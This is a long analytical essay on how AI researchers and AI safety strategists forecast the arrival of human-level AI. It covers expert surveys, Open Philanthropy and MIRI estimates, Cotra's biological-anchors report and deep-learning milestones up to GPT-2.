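Zhang and colleagues did not publish these forecasts until June 2022, so most strategists could not have read them in 2019. But several co-authors, including Allan Dafoe, worked in the governance programme that began at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, so part of the community could have learned the results early.

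### Why the answers were fragile

The definitions grew stricter between the first two surveys, and that alone could have pushed the dates back. A machine that does most jobs as well as a typical person is much easier to build than one that does everything better and more cheaply. The move from 2040 to 2061 therefore doesn't show that researchers had become more pessimistic. Gruetzemacher's figures suggest how much the last few tasks matter, since going from 90% of tasks to 99% doubled the expected wait. The new respondents in 2019 were again given an easier definition. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) warned that such rewording made many of the 2019 answers hard to compare with its own.

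These dates are also hard to use for planning political work, because none of the definitions corresponds to when politicians would become alarmed by AI. That might happen long before AI could do every human task.

The wording affected forecasts even when the definitions were nearly equivalent. In 2016 Grace and colleagues asked some of their respondents, chosen at random, when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast gave this a 10% chance within 20 years and a 50% chance within 122. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should also beat them at every job, yet the 50% date for all jobs was 77 years later than the one for all tasks.

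People who got the jobs question had first estimated when AI could do the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. Perhaps thinking about particular jobs reminded them of difficulties that people asked about "every task" could overlook, but nobody has established the cause. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, found a gap of more than sixty years between answers to the two questions in each of three survey rounds and could not explain it.

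Answers also depended on whether respondents had to supply a year or a probability. AI Impacts, the small Berkeley research project where Grace worked, published the fuller results in *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). Researchers who were asked when the chance of HLMI would reach 50% gave a median of 40 years from then. Those who were asked for the chance of HLMI within 40 years gave a median of 30%. If the two groups held the same beliefs, the second figure should have been 50%. Earlier research had not established which form of question produces better forecasts, so Grace and colleagues averaged the results from both. Müller and Bostrom had asked only for years, the form that tends to give earlier dates.

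The largest gap between groups of researchers was geographical. In 2016, researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected a 50% chance of HLMI within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who took theirs in North America. The medians were 28 years for China and 76 for the United States. Seniority and citation counts did not predict a researcher's answer. A strategist in California who asked American-trained colleagues would probably have heard dates well beyond the survey's headline figure, while one in Beijing might have heard much earlier dates.

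The people who answered may also not have been typical. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a longtime critic of AI, refused to take part in the first survey and told Müller and Bostrom that the questionnaire was biased and "a waste of time." They pressed 28 other non-respondents and got only three answers, too few to tell whether sceptics were missing. A recent review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), says that such surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field. Having too few sceptics or too many optimists would make the published dates too early.

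These researchers were also experts in building AI, which is a different skill from forecasting it. Grace and colleagues acknowledged that political experts in a long-term study had predicted events less accurately than crude extrapolation did. They hoped AI would be more regular than politics, because progress in areas such as computer hardware had followed steady trends for decades.

### A median that stayed put while other forecasts moved

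The long-range forecast hardly changed between 2016 and 2019. When Zhang and colleagues recalculated the 2016 answers by their own method, they got even odds of human-level AI by 2058, compared with 2060 for the 2019 respondents, a difference well within the noise. Between the two surveys, OpenAI had announced GPT-2, which wrote passable paragraphs, and researchers had made rapid progress on other language tasks.

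The 49 people who answered in both 2016 and 2019 moved their forecast later, from 2062 to 2076, but the change was not statistically significant and came mostly from 22 of them. Those 22 gave probabilities, and their median chance of high-level machine intelligence within 40 years fell from 22% to 10%. The other 27 gave years, and their median date for even odds moved slightly earlier, from 47 years away in 2016 to 40 years away in 2019. These details weaken what would otherwise be strong evidence against shorter timelines, since it compares the same people over time.

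By contrast, 13 of 18 forecasts for particular achievements became earlier, even though the 2019 question required somebody to achieve the feat publicly and the 2016 question only required it to be feasible. The 2016 respondents, on the recalculated figures, gave even odds of an AI writing a *New York Times* bestseller by 2059, and the 2019 respondents gave even odds by 2034. The original 2016 paper had put the date at 2049, using a different way of combining answers. The date for matching the best entrants in the Putnam, a hard mathematics contest for undergraduates, moved 29 years earlier.

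A critic of political restraint could fairly call this a warning sign. Zhang and colleagues suggested that advances in language processing might explain the bestseller result. But about 36 people forecast each milestone, and only three of the 18 changes were statistically significant, on one of the two tests the team used. The change for the bestseller was not one of them. Someone who saw these results in 2019 had reason to look harder at language models, but did not yet have proof that experts had changed their minds.

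Oddly, the long-range forecast did not change in response. Zhang and colleagues found no correlation between the dates individual researchers gave for human-level AI and the dates they gave for milestones such as an AI bestseller. Similarly, in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, respondents with short and long timelines predicted the year's developments about equally well. If long-range dates are this loosely connected to near-term expectations, a strategist waiting for the median to move could see a good deal of progress first.

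### What a reader of medians misses

The abstract of the 2016 survey gives a 50% chance of AI outperforming humans at all tasks within 45 years and of automating all jobs within 120. The 10% chance within nine years appears only in the body. Someone who read only the abstract could easily have concluded that the researchers saw no urgency, even though their combined forecast gave a substantial chance of arrival well before the median year.

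Suppose a strategist in 2017 wanted the chance of HLMI by 2036, twenty years after the survey. The paper gives 10% by 2025 and 50% by 2061. The simplest estimate for the years between comes from drawing a straight line from one point to the other:

10% + (2036 − 2025) / (2061 − 2025) × 40% ≈ 22%.

So the researchers' estimates implied more than a one in five chance that machines would outperform humans at everything within two decades. Anyone who planned as if 2061 were the arrival date would have ignored that chance.

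The 22% is rough because the true curve may not be straight. It also depends on how the survey team combined hundreds of forecasts. Each respondent gave three points, such as a 10% chance in 15 years, 50% in 40 and 90% in 100. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's points, then averaged the curves' probabilities for each year. Zhang and colleagues also fitted a curve to each person's points, but then took the median shape parameter and the median scale parameter across respondents and drew a single curve from those two medians.

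The choice of method has little effect on the median date but a large effect on the probabilities for early years. Suppose nine researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2025 at 1% and one puts it at 91%. The average is 10%, but the median is 1%. The 2016 answers give a 10% chance by 2025 under the original method, while the later method gives 2% by 2025 and about 16% by 2036. Zhang and colleagues preferred their method partly because of evidence that it produces more accurate forecasts. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) shows that combining such answers into one curve involves several judgement calls of this kind.

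The uncombined answers are lower still. Researchers asked directly in 2016 for the chance of HLMI within 20 years gave a median of 10%. The combined answers to the question about all jobs also gave a 10% chance within 20 years. A careful reader in 2017 could therefore have defended any figure from about 10% to 22% for 2036. (Researchers asked for the probability that all jobs would be automated within 20 years gave a median of 0.01%, which shows how much the wording could change an answer.) The later method was not yet in use for these surveys, so the evidence published at the time pointed to the upper part of that range.

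The surveys also covered what researchers expected to happen after human-level AI. In both of the first two, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would far surpass humans within two years of reaching HLMI. The typical researcher therefore thought governments would very probably have more than two years between human-level AI and anything much more powerful. In 2016 the median respondent also gave a 5% chance that the long-run outcome would be extremely bad, such as human extinction.

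Such answers did not make AI researchers obvious allies for a campaign. Many of them accepted that the risk was real but thought it could wait. Nearly half of the 2016 respondents wanted society to give safety research a higher priority, and about one in ten wanted a lower one. But when Grace and colleagues showed them Stuart Russell's argument that a capable system may pursue the wrong goal, 63% said that working on this problem now was less valuable than working on other problems in the field.

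### How the milestone forecasts turned out

Nobody in 2019 could check a forecast for 2060, but the surveys also included forecasts for much nearer dates. In 2016, researchers gave 20 of 32 AI milestones at least even odds of being feasible within ten years. If milestones had consistently arrived earlier than researchers predicted, strategists would have had reason to expect human-level AI sooner too.

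Zhang and colleagues compared the forecasts with what had happened by 1 January 2022. On the recalculated curves, the 2016 forecasts implied that about four of the milestones in their comparison would have been reached by then, and two had. The 2019 forecasts implied between one and two, and one had been reached. Both results are compatible with well-calibrated forecasts, though if anything the surveyed researchers had expected slightly too much progress.

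The individual errors went in both directions:

- **Poker.** A program called Pluribus beat top professionals in results published in July 2019, about two years before the date at which the 2016 respondents had given even odds.
- **Atari games.** In March 2020 DeepMind reported a system, Agent57, that beat the human benchmark on the full set of classic games. The 2016 respondents had given even odds by late 2033 on the recalculated curve, or by about 2025 in the original paper. Those who answered in 2019, some six months before the announcement, still gave 2024.
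- **Angry Birds.** Researchers in both years expected AI to beat the best human players at this game before it reached any of the other milestones. It had not done so by 2022, possibly because no large laboratory had tried.
- **StarCraft.** DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top 0.15% of players on the European server but did not beat the very best, so it did not count.

A strategist who compared the forecasts with events through the end of 2021 would have found no clear sign that AI researchers were too conservative. This slightly helps the defenders of restraint, but a handful of events is weak evidence of a forecaster's accuracy. The count also left out some of the most relevant evidence. Zhang and colleagues thought AI might already be able to meet several language milestones, such as writing a good history essay or answering factual questions from the internet, but they knew of nobody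 who had run the tests. The count also stopped eleven months before ChatGPT, so it misses the years in which AI improved most at language and mathematics.

When Grace and colleagues compared 18 of the 2016 task forecasts with those from 2022 and 2023, they found that 15 had moved later and three earlier. The 2019 forecasts, by contrast, had shifted towards earlier dates. The survey teams worded the tasks and combined the answers differently, so it is unclear whether expectations moved earlier or later after 2016.

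### What later surveys found

Researchers' median forecast for HLMI barely moved until after the release of ChatGPT, which changed the politics of AI. In a follow-up survey run between June and August 2022, a few months before that release, 738 researchers answered the same questions as in 2016. They gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2060, one year earlier than the 2016 forecast, and a 10% chance by 2029, four years later than before.

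For the next round, in October 2023, Grace and colleagues collected responses from 2,778 researchers, drawn from six publication venues instead of two. The date by which respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. The wider sample does not explain the change, since researchers from the original two conferences held similar views to the rest. The equivalent date for the automation of all jobs moved from 2164 to 2116. As in earlier rounds, the answers were inconsistent. Respondents who gave years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while the answers of those who gave probabilities implied 34 years.

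A strategist who distrusted AI researchers' forecasts and turned to expert forecasters in 2022 would apparently have found no more reason for urgency. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation close to the community, describes a 2022 exercise with 33 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting political events. Their median estimate was a 25% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2048, on a definition less demanding than HLMI in some respects.

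Expert panels still give fairly distant dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 that used another definition: AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such AI existed before 2100. If that happened, the median expert expected it by 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Some specialists in AI forecasting expect much faster progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predicted in November that AI systems so good at research that a company would choose them over the best human team would probably arrive in 2027.

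Researchers' views on what to do about AI have also changed. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the researchers favour slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. Ten years earlier, most of the researchers Grace's team surveyed thought even technical work on Russell's problem was less valuable than other research in their field.

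## What did AI safety strategists themselves expect?

Several of the people who chose restraint published their own forecasts between 2015 and 2022 rather than simply adopting the surveyed researchers' median date, and they paid more attention to the chance of an early arrival. This matters for a common defence of restraint, that strategists stayed out of politics because they thought there was plenty of time.

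### Why Open Philanthropy planned for an early arrival

Open Philanthropy began by reviewing what was known about AI timelines. Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher there who had previously run MIRI, wrote the review and last updated it in July 2016. He first defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) more precisely than most existing forecasts did. To qualify, a machine had to match the median worker in 95% of the occupations on the US government's list, with at most six months' training and at no more than 10,000 times the cost.

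Muehlhauser thought only one survey, Müller and Bostrom's poll of the most-cited AI researchers, had asked suitable people. Its mean date for even odds was 2072, much later than the median of 2050, because some respondents gave dates far in the future. He also looked at forecasts that estimate how much computation a human brain performs and then project when a computer that powerful will be affordable. One method implied that such hardware already cost about $3 an hour, while another put the date somewhere between 2042 and 2087. He gave these forecasts very little weight because estimates of the brain's computation differed by many orders of magnitude and most AI scientists he had spoken to expected software to be the bottleneck.

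He concluded that people knew "very little" about timelines. His 70% confidence interval ran from 10 to 120 years. He also confidently predicted no HLMI within ten years, so most of the other 30% presumably lay beyond 120. He had noticed that when he changed someone's mind about one part of a forecast, such as how much the field's past failures should count, the person's overall date rarely moved. He suspected that the same might be true of his own forecast.

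In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (May 2016), the foundation's head, Holden Karnofsky, put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10% or more. He was fairly confident that the most thorough possible investigation would support at least 10%, and highly confident that it would support at least 1%. Transformative AI was Open Philanthropy's term, and he meant it to cover more than HLMI. It could include, for example, a system that did scientific research but few other jobs, if that system brought about a change on the scale of the industrial revolution.

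Karnofsky gave the surveys little weight because he thought most respondents had answered off the cuff, without breaking the question into parts. He also saw serious problems that could skew their dates in either direction. Enthusiasm for AI might have made the dates too early, while extrapolating from past progress, without allowing for the money and people then pouring into the field, might have made them too late.

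He relied more on long discussions with three friends, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, who were early-career machine learning researchers. (Amodei and Olah later helped found the AI company Anthropic.) With three other researchers, they listed "core open problems", kinds of reasoning that people can do but nobody had yet reproduced in a machine.

The argument depended on how many separate advances AI still needed. Progress will come piece by piece, and probably slowly, if every human skill requires its own algorithm, but it could come quickly and on many fronts if a few general methods can produce most skills. Karnofsky thought the evidence allowed either possibility, but that the recent successes of deep learning, which trains large artificial neural networks on data, had made the second more plausible. The list of open problems was not obviously long, many of them might share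 a solution, and none clearly required decades of trial and error. One to three more breakthroughs as general as deep learning might therefore be enough. The combined judgement of the people who worked on the list suggested a chance of at least 10%.

Outsiders could check little of this because the list was unpublished and the conversations were private, and Karnofsky acknowledged that his advisers were not a representative sample. But his 10% was a considered estimate, not just a way of saying that the outcome couldn't be ruled out. He said what would have lowered it, such as a longer and more varied list of problems, and he gave meat grown from stem cells no more than a 5% chance of competing with ordinary meat within 20 years.

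Karnofsky's 10% was lower than the surveys implied. A straight line between the most-cited researchers' dates for a 10% and a 50% chance gives about 28% by 2036 using their median answers and about 12% using their means. Because his figure was a minimum, his best guess may have been closer to theirs. He wrote that without it, Open Philanthropy would probably still have worked on AI, but would not have given it such high priority. The foundation was spending money largely because of the chance that AI would arrive well before the median date.

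### MIRI expected AI sooner and became quieter

A year later, on 30 April 2017, MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) reported that senior staff now thought an early arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), or roughly human-level AI, more likely than before. MIRI gave several reasons:

- AI research had become more exciting and better funded, so it would probably attract more talented people.
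- Leading groups such as DeepMind, OpenAI and Facebook's AI laboratory had made AGI their stated goal.
- These groups were showing clearer signs of profitability.
- DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo had beaten top professionals without any large conceptual advance, which suggested that matching people in other areas might take fewer breakthroughs than MIRI had assumed.

On average, MIRI's researchers gave a moderately higher probability to AGI before 2035 than they had a year or two earlier. They disagreed with one another, and their combined estimate was still a medium-to-high probability that nobody would have built AGI by 2035.

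MIRI responded by moving closer to the leading laboratories. It reasoned that if AGI came soon, few important new developers would have time to enter the field, so the existing ones would have more influence over the outcome. MIRI planned to exchange ideas mainly with OpenAI and DeepMind, other safety researchers such as those at FHI, and funders such as Open Philanthropy, and it listed no governments. MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, would spend less time on broad communications and more on research. MIRI would also keep its new lines of research private until at least late 2017, partly to avoid helping anyone build AGI sooner.

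This counts against the defence that strategists held back because they thought they had decades. MIRI came to think it might have less time, and it did less broad communication. A belief in short timelines can favour restraint, because a public campaign may take many years to change the law, while a conversation with a laboratory's safety team could affect its work within months. MIRI did not make that comparison explicitly, but its reasoning about which organisations would matter is consistent with it.

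The post shows that a shift towards shorter timelines was not enough to make MIRI more political, but it can't show that shorter timelines caused MIRI to avoid politics. MIRI was already cutting back its outreach, and the outreach it described targeted AI researchers more than voters. It had begun to focus on a few laboratories after researchers from several of them published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016. Soares also handed much of the communications work to a colleague instead of dropping it.

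A weaker version of the defence still holds. Someone who gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2036 could think that it would probably come later, and that politicians would be easier to persuade once AI was more impressive. But this defence rests mainly on a judgement about politics, and it doesn't settle whether Karnofsky's published 10% already justified modest preparation.

### Other views a strategist could have heard

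Prominent AI researchers disagreed by centuries about when human-level AI would arrive. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, said in a 2011 interview that he saw a 50% chance of it by 2028. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a November 2018 talk that nobody could rule out AGI in the near term.

At the other extreme, Andrew Ng, who had led AI research at Google and Baidu, compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He said it might be a problem in hundreds or thousands of years. In a list of dated predictions published on 1 January 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks gave 2048 as the date for a robot that seems as intelligent as a dog.

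Strategists knew about the sceptics. Karnofsky quoted Ng's remark in 2016 and thought Ng might be right about some forms of AI, but could find no systematic argument for the view. Nor could a strategist have just deferred to the people building AI, because Legg and Ng were both building it and they disagreed.

### From Cotra's report to her revision

In September 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, published *Forecasting transformative AI with biological anchors*, a long draft report meant to give AI timelines a better basis. It estimates how much computation it would take to train a transformative model and when somebody could afford that much. In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an interview on the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Cotra explained that she used the date of affordability as a proxy for the actual arrival date, which could be earlier or later.

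The calculation has three parts. The first is the amount of computation that training would need with the methods of 2020, R. The second is how fast better methods reduce that amount, expressed as the number of years, h, that it takes to halve. The third is what a developer can buy, which is the budget for training, S, multiplied by the computation that a dollar buys, F. Training becomes affordable in the first year t for which

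S(t) × F(t) ≥ R × 2^(−(t − 2020)/h).

R is by far the most uncertain quantity. Cotra used six hypotheses about it, most of which take their scale from biology. A commenter on Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* (2025) quotes her median figures. The lowest, about 10^28 operations, starts from the computation a human brain performs while a person grows up. The highest, about 10^41, starts from the computation of all animal brains over the course of evolution. In one of the hypotheses in between, the requirement starts at about 3 × 10^34 operations and halves every two years until it has fallen a thousandfold, which takes about 20 years. Her forecast weighted all six by how plausible she found each.

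Cotra estimated about a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a 50% chance by about 2050. She counted AI as transformative only if it could make the world economy grow about ten times faster, or 20% to 30% a year.

Because the hypotheses differ by a factor of ten trillion, the result depends heavily on how much weight each one gets. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher known for forecasting faster progress, recalls putting his own numbers into Cotra's spreadsheet and getting a median of around 2030. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, replied that if the same method can produce 2030 or 2050, the answer must come from the forecaster's intuition. Kokotajlo accepted that people fit models to their intuitions, but said that using this model had changed his.

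Karnofsky (2021) made a more limited claim for the report in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He wrote that transformative AI would almost certainly not come about in the way the model assumed, but that the model could still show which forecasts were hard to defend. He thought a reasonable person could put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 anywhere from 10% to 50%. His own estimates, in *AI Timelines* the same year, were more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two in three by 2100.

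Kokotajlo objected in November 2021, writing that he would be mildly surprised if AI had not brought the world to a point of no return by 2036. Karnofsky answered that OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had been out for more than a year, and seemingly nobody had got it to do economically useful work in anything like the way a person does. That was a fair observation about 2021, and a reader could reasonably have sided with either man.

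Cotra's forecast then moved much closer to Kokotajlo's. In August 2022, about four months before ChatGPT, she put the chance of transformative AI at 35% by 2036 and 50% by 2040. Her main reason was that she now expected a less capable system to be enough, because AI that could automate most AI research would speed up progress so much that AI able to automate the rest of science would soon follow.

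| Date | Forecaster | What arrives | Chance by 2036 | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2016 | Karnofsky | Transformative AI | At least 10% | – |
| July 2016 | Muehlhauser | HLMI | – | – (70% interval: 2026 to 2136) |
| April 2017 | MIRI staff, combined | AGI | No figure, but moderately higher than a year or two before | – |
| September 2020 | Cotra | Transformative AI | About 15% | About 2050 |
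| 2021 | Karnofsky | Transformative AI | More than 10% | About 2060 |
| August 2022 | Cotra | Transformative AI | About 35% | About 2040 |

Karnofsky's published figure for 2036 hardly changed between 2016 and 2021, although deep learning advanced a great deal in that time. He gave only a minimum, so his actual estimate may have moved more. Cotra's figure more than doubled in two years. By August 2022, anyone who followed Open Philanthropy's forecasts therefore had a clear reason to reconsider their plans, although the surveyed researchers' median stayed near 2060 that summer. They then had very little time to prepare before 2023.

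In February 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judged that the report had been right about most of its premises, including the importance of scaling, but that a date in the 2050s no longer seemed plausible. But the forecaster Matthew Barnett had written in December 2025 that about 2050 was still a reasonable median for AI that meets Cotra's definition.

### What people later said they had believed

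The published record may make the community look more relaxed than it was. In December 2025 Yudkowsky accused Open Philanthropy and its Oxford allies of letting badly mistaken timelines, with medians of 30 years or more, control funding. He asked for evidence to the contrary, and Toby Ord provided some of the best in the replies on the Effective Altruism Forum.

In 2017 Ord asked well-known FHI staff, though not Nick Bostrom, to draw curves of their probability that AGI would arrive by each year, without seeing one another's. The eight median dates were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079, so six of the eight gave AGI at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2035. These forecasts were recorded at the time rather than recalled later, but Ord released them eight years afterwards, in answer to a criticism of people like him. Eight people at one institute also may not represent the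 rest of the community.

The philosopher William MacAskill remembered a "Great AI Timelines Scare of 2017", when a couple of leading safety researchers argued that AGI might be five years away. He also recalled that Ord's median at the time was 15 years, slightly less than the 17 years shown on Ord's own curve.

Some people may have deliberately kept quiet about their short timelines. A commenter on LessWrong recalled a confidential talk in 2018 by two people whom Open Philanthropy treated as senior advisers on AI. The speakers took short timelines seriously but did not want to say so publicly, in case it persuaded others that AI was important without persuading them that it was dangerous. An anonymous recollection of unnamed speakers proves little, though MIRI had published a similar reason for keeping its research private. If such secrecy was common, it weakens the excuse that nobody saw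 AI coming, but it also left outsiders with less evidence to act on.

Strategists' published views could also lag behind what they believed because reports took time to finish. Two months after ChatGPT's release, Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy published a report on how fast AI might take off. Someone who worked on it says the basic model was in a spreadsheet by December 2021 and that Davidson spent the next year on new features, feedback and checks.

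Karnofsky replied to Yudkowsky on LessWrong that his 2021 posts fairly described what he had believed for several years, and that a 10% to 50% chance by 2036 had felt like plenty of reason for urgency. He added that between 2016 and 2022 he had spent significant time asking what Open Philanthropy should do if it had only ten, five or three years. His published estimates support what he said about his earlier beliefs. What he said about his planning is a recollection offered in defense of his own record, and confirming it would take internal documents from those years. He also conceded that Kokotajlo had been closer to the truth in 2021.

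Yudkowsky had said in advance that a published 10% would not change his mind. He compared it to a well-dressed expert on a sinking ship calmly telling passengers there is a 10% chance of trouble within the week, while someone else tries to get them into the lifeboats. He complains partly that a modest number from a respected funder may have reassured people who would otherwise have been alarmed. Others replied that almost everyone outside the community thought AGI was much further off, so Open Philanthropy's figure should have made people more worried.

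Karnofsky remembered that many people with the shortest timelines had wanted Open Philanthropy to spend more on technical research and put less effort into policy. This recollection also serves his interests, since it makes his critics' advice look worse than his own choices. But it fits what MIRI wrote in 2017, before anyone had a reason to defend their record in light of ChatGPT.

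## What did deep-learning progress up to GPT-2 show at the time?

The strategists who published forecasts between 2015 and 2022 all saw the same series of deep-learning results. A competent observer at the time could read most of these results in at least two ways, though in retrospect they seem to lead straight to ChatGPT. The reading that favoured patience was reasonable in 2016, weaker by 2019 and hard to defend by 2021.

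### From photographs to Go

In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won an annual contest in labelling photographs. For 15% of the images, the correct label was missing from its five best guesses, compared with 26% for the runner-up. Its three inventors, at the University of Toronto, used ideas that were decades old to train a large network on 1.2 million labelled images, which took five or six days on two graphics chips. By 2015 the best networks made fewer errors on this test than a person who had practised for it.

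An optimist could conclude that data and computing power had replaced years of hand-built software for vision and might do the same for other skills. A sceptic could reply that a child doesn't need a million labelled pictures to learn to recognise objects. Researchers had also found in 2013 that changes too small for a person to notice could make such networks mislabel an image.

There was also some reason to expect steady change. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) found that improvements in algorithms were mostly small and added up to fairly smooth curves over several years. The gains were 50% to 100% as large as those from better hardware. A strategist who read this in 2014 could reasonably expect some warning before powerful AI arrived.

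AlphaGo tested that expectation. In January 2016 DeepMind announced that it had beaten the European Go champion, Fan Hui, by five games to nil. Scientific American reported that it had also won 494 of 495 games against the best existing programs. In March it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. AlphaGo used neural networks to suggest plausible moves and to judge who was winning, so it needed to search only the most promising lines of play. It learned first from human games and then by playing against itself.

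AlphaGo's win came sooner than many people had expected, but later accounts have exaggerated the surprise. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote the leading program Crazy Stone, guessed that a machine would beat a top player without a handicap in "maybe ten years", or around 2024, though he added that he didn't like making predictions. But Engelking writes in *Go, Go AlphaGo* that experts had thought even 2030 would be a stretch.

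Miles Brundage, who wrote the 2017 career guide to AI policy, found forecasts that were much closer. In early 2015 he had asked Michael Bowling, whose team had solved a form of poker, how long superhuman Go would take, and Bowling had said five years at most. In 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita had extended the trend in the strength of Go programs and arrived at 2015, one year too early. Brundage also pointed out that part of the jump had come from spending more on hardware, since the largest version of AlphaGo ran on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics chips, far more than any earlier Go program had used.

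The effect of that spending was itself open to two readings. Go and chess players measure strength in Elo points, and a player who is d points stronger than an opponent can expect to outscore them by a ratio of

10^(d/400).

*Performance Trends in AI* (2017) pointed out that exponential growth in AlphaGo's hardware had produced only roughly linear growth in its Elo rating, and concluded that doing better would take new algorithms as well. Whether this showed diminishing returns depended on the scale used. A lead of 400 Elo points means an expected score ratio of ten to one, so a linear rise in Elo is an exponential rise in the ratio of scores against a fixed opponent, as the essay acknowledged.

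Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI immediately wrote that AlphaGo was a sign that little time was left, unlike Deep Blue's chess victory or robotic cars. AlphaGo also contributed to MIRI's shift towards shorter timelines the next year. Others were calmer. One expert quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?* (2016), published before the match with Lee, thought superhuman play was now within reach but still ranked Deep Blue above AlphaGo, because Deep Blue had beaten the best human chess player.

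The best argument for calm was that Go has fixed rules, both players can see the whole board, and every game has a clear winner, so a program can learn by playing itself millions of times. Most human work has none of these features. In 2016 this was a reasonable judgement about AlphaGo, but it gave no information about other methods.

### The transformer and the growth in computing power

In June 2017 researchers at Google published a new design for neural networks, the transformer. Earlier translation networks read a sentence one word at a time and kept a running summary. A transformer takes in all the words together and calculates, for each one, how much weight to give every other. These calculations can run at the same time on many chips, which makes it practical to train much larger models.

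Few people outside the field had reason to notice the new design. The original paper was mainly about translation, where the design performed better than earlier ones and used much less computation. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* later calculated that it had outperformed a leading network from three years earlier with 61 times less computation. These results did not imply that the same design would one day write essays and computer code.

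OpenAI's *AI and compute*, published in May 2018, estimated that the computation used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo that learned without human games. That is about 18 doublings in a little over five years, or one every 3.4 months. If computation had doubled every two years, the traditional pace of computer hardware, it would have grown only sevenfold. Most of the growth came from researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them.

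OpenAI thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would soon stop. The largest training runs used hardware that cost a few million dollars, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware. OpenAI urged people to start work on safety and misuse immediately and to "get out ahead of these trends rather than belatedly reacting to them." It had an obvious interest in people seeing large-scale AI as important, and the post ended by inviting readers to apply for jobs at the company. But outsiders could check the post's public calculations.

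Two researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute examined the trend and doubted that it could last. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, estimated that private companies could sustain it for only another 3.5 to 4.5 years before the cost became too high. Ben Garfinkel also expected it to end soon and was sceptical about what it implied. *On AI and Compute*, a forum post on the debate, says that OpenAI's figures at first made its author feel that powerful AI was closer than people thought. In response to Garfinkel, the post raises the good question of whether the trend might stop only after AI systems were using more computation than a human brain. Carey had suggested a milestone of this kind, the computation needed to run a brain for 18 years.

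The sceptics were proved right about the trend sooner than Carey had expected. OpenAI's figures imply that AlphaGo Zero took about 1,700 petaflop/s-days to train. (One petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion operations a second for a day.) GPT-3, the language model OpenAI published 31 months later, took about 3,600. That is roughly twice as much, whereas doubling every 3.4 months would have multiplied it by about 550. Yet GPT-3 changed many people's minds about AI. DeepMind had already used about half as much computation on a board game, and OpenAI got a very different result by using it on language.

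OpenAI's analysis contained a clue to this, though hardly anyone could have recognised it. An appendix lists noteworthy results that needed very little computation, including the original transformer, which used 0.089 petaflop/s-days, while AlphaGo Zero used about 20,000 times more.

### What GPT-2 could and could not do

OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. It was a transformer with 1.5 billion parameters (numbers adjusted during training), more than ten times as many as its predecessor. OpenAI trained it on 40 gigabytes of text from about eight million web pages. To find pages worth reading, the developers collected links that Reddit users had posted and others had upvoted.

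The training task was to predict the next word, or fragment of a word. A language model treats the probability of a text x as the product of the probabilities of its n parts, each given everything before it:

p(x) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁).

Training adjusts the parameters so that the model gives higher probabilities to what people wrote. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) suspected in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* that learning to predict text could teach a model many other tasks. Web pages contain questions followed by answers, and English phrases followed by their French translations, so a model that has learned to answer and translate will predict such pages better.

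GPT-2's developers tested this by giving it tasks it hadn't been specifically trained to do. To get a summary, for example, they added "TL;DR:" (short for "too long; didn't read") after a news article and let the model continue. GPT-2 set records on seven of eight standard tests of language modelling. It answered questions about a passage at least as well as three of four older systems that had trained on more than 127,000 examples. It could also translate some French into English, which surprised its developers because they had tried to remove foreign-language pages from the data, leaving only about 10 megabytes of French.

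GPT-2 was also bad at most practical tasks. Its summaries scored barely better than three sentences chosen at random from the article, and its translations into French were slightly worse than word-by-word substitution. It answered 4.1% of a set of factual questions correctly, while systems that could look things up answered 30% to 50%. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reported that it usually took a few attempts to get a good passage. About half the attempts were reasonable on familiar topics such as Brexit, but the model often did poorly on technical subjects, and it sometimes described fires burning under water. Radford and colleagues judged that its performance without further training was "still far from use-able" for practical purposes.

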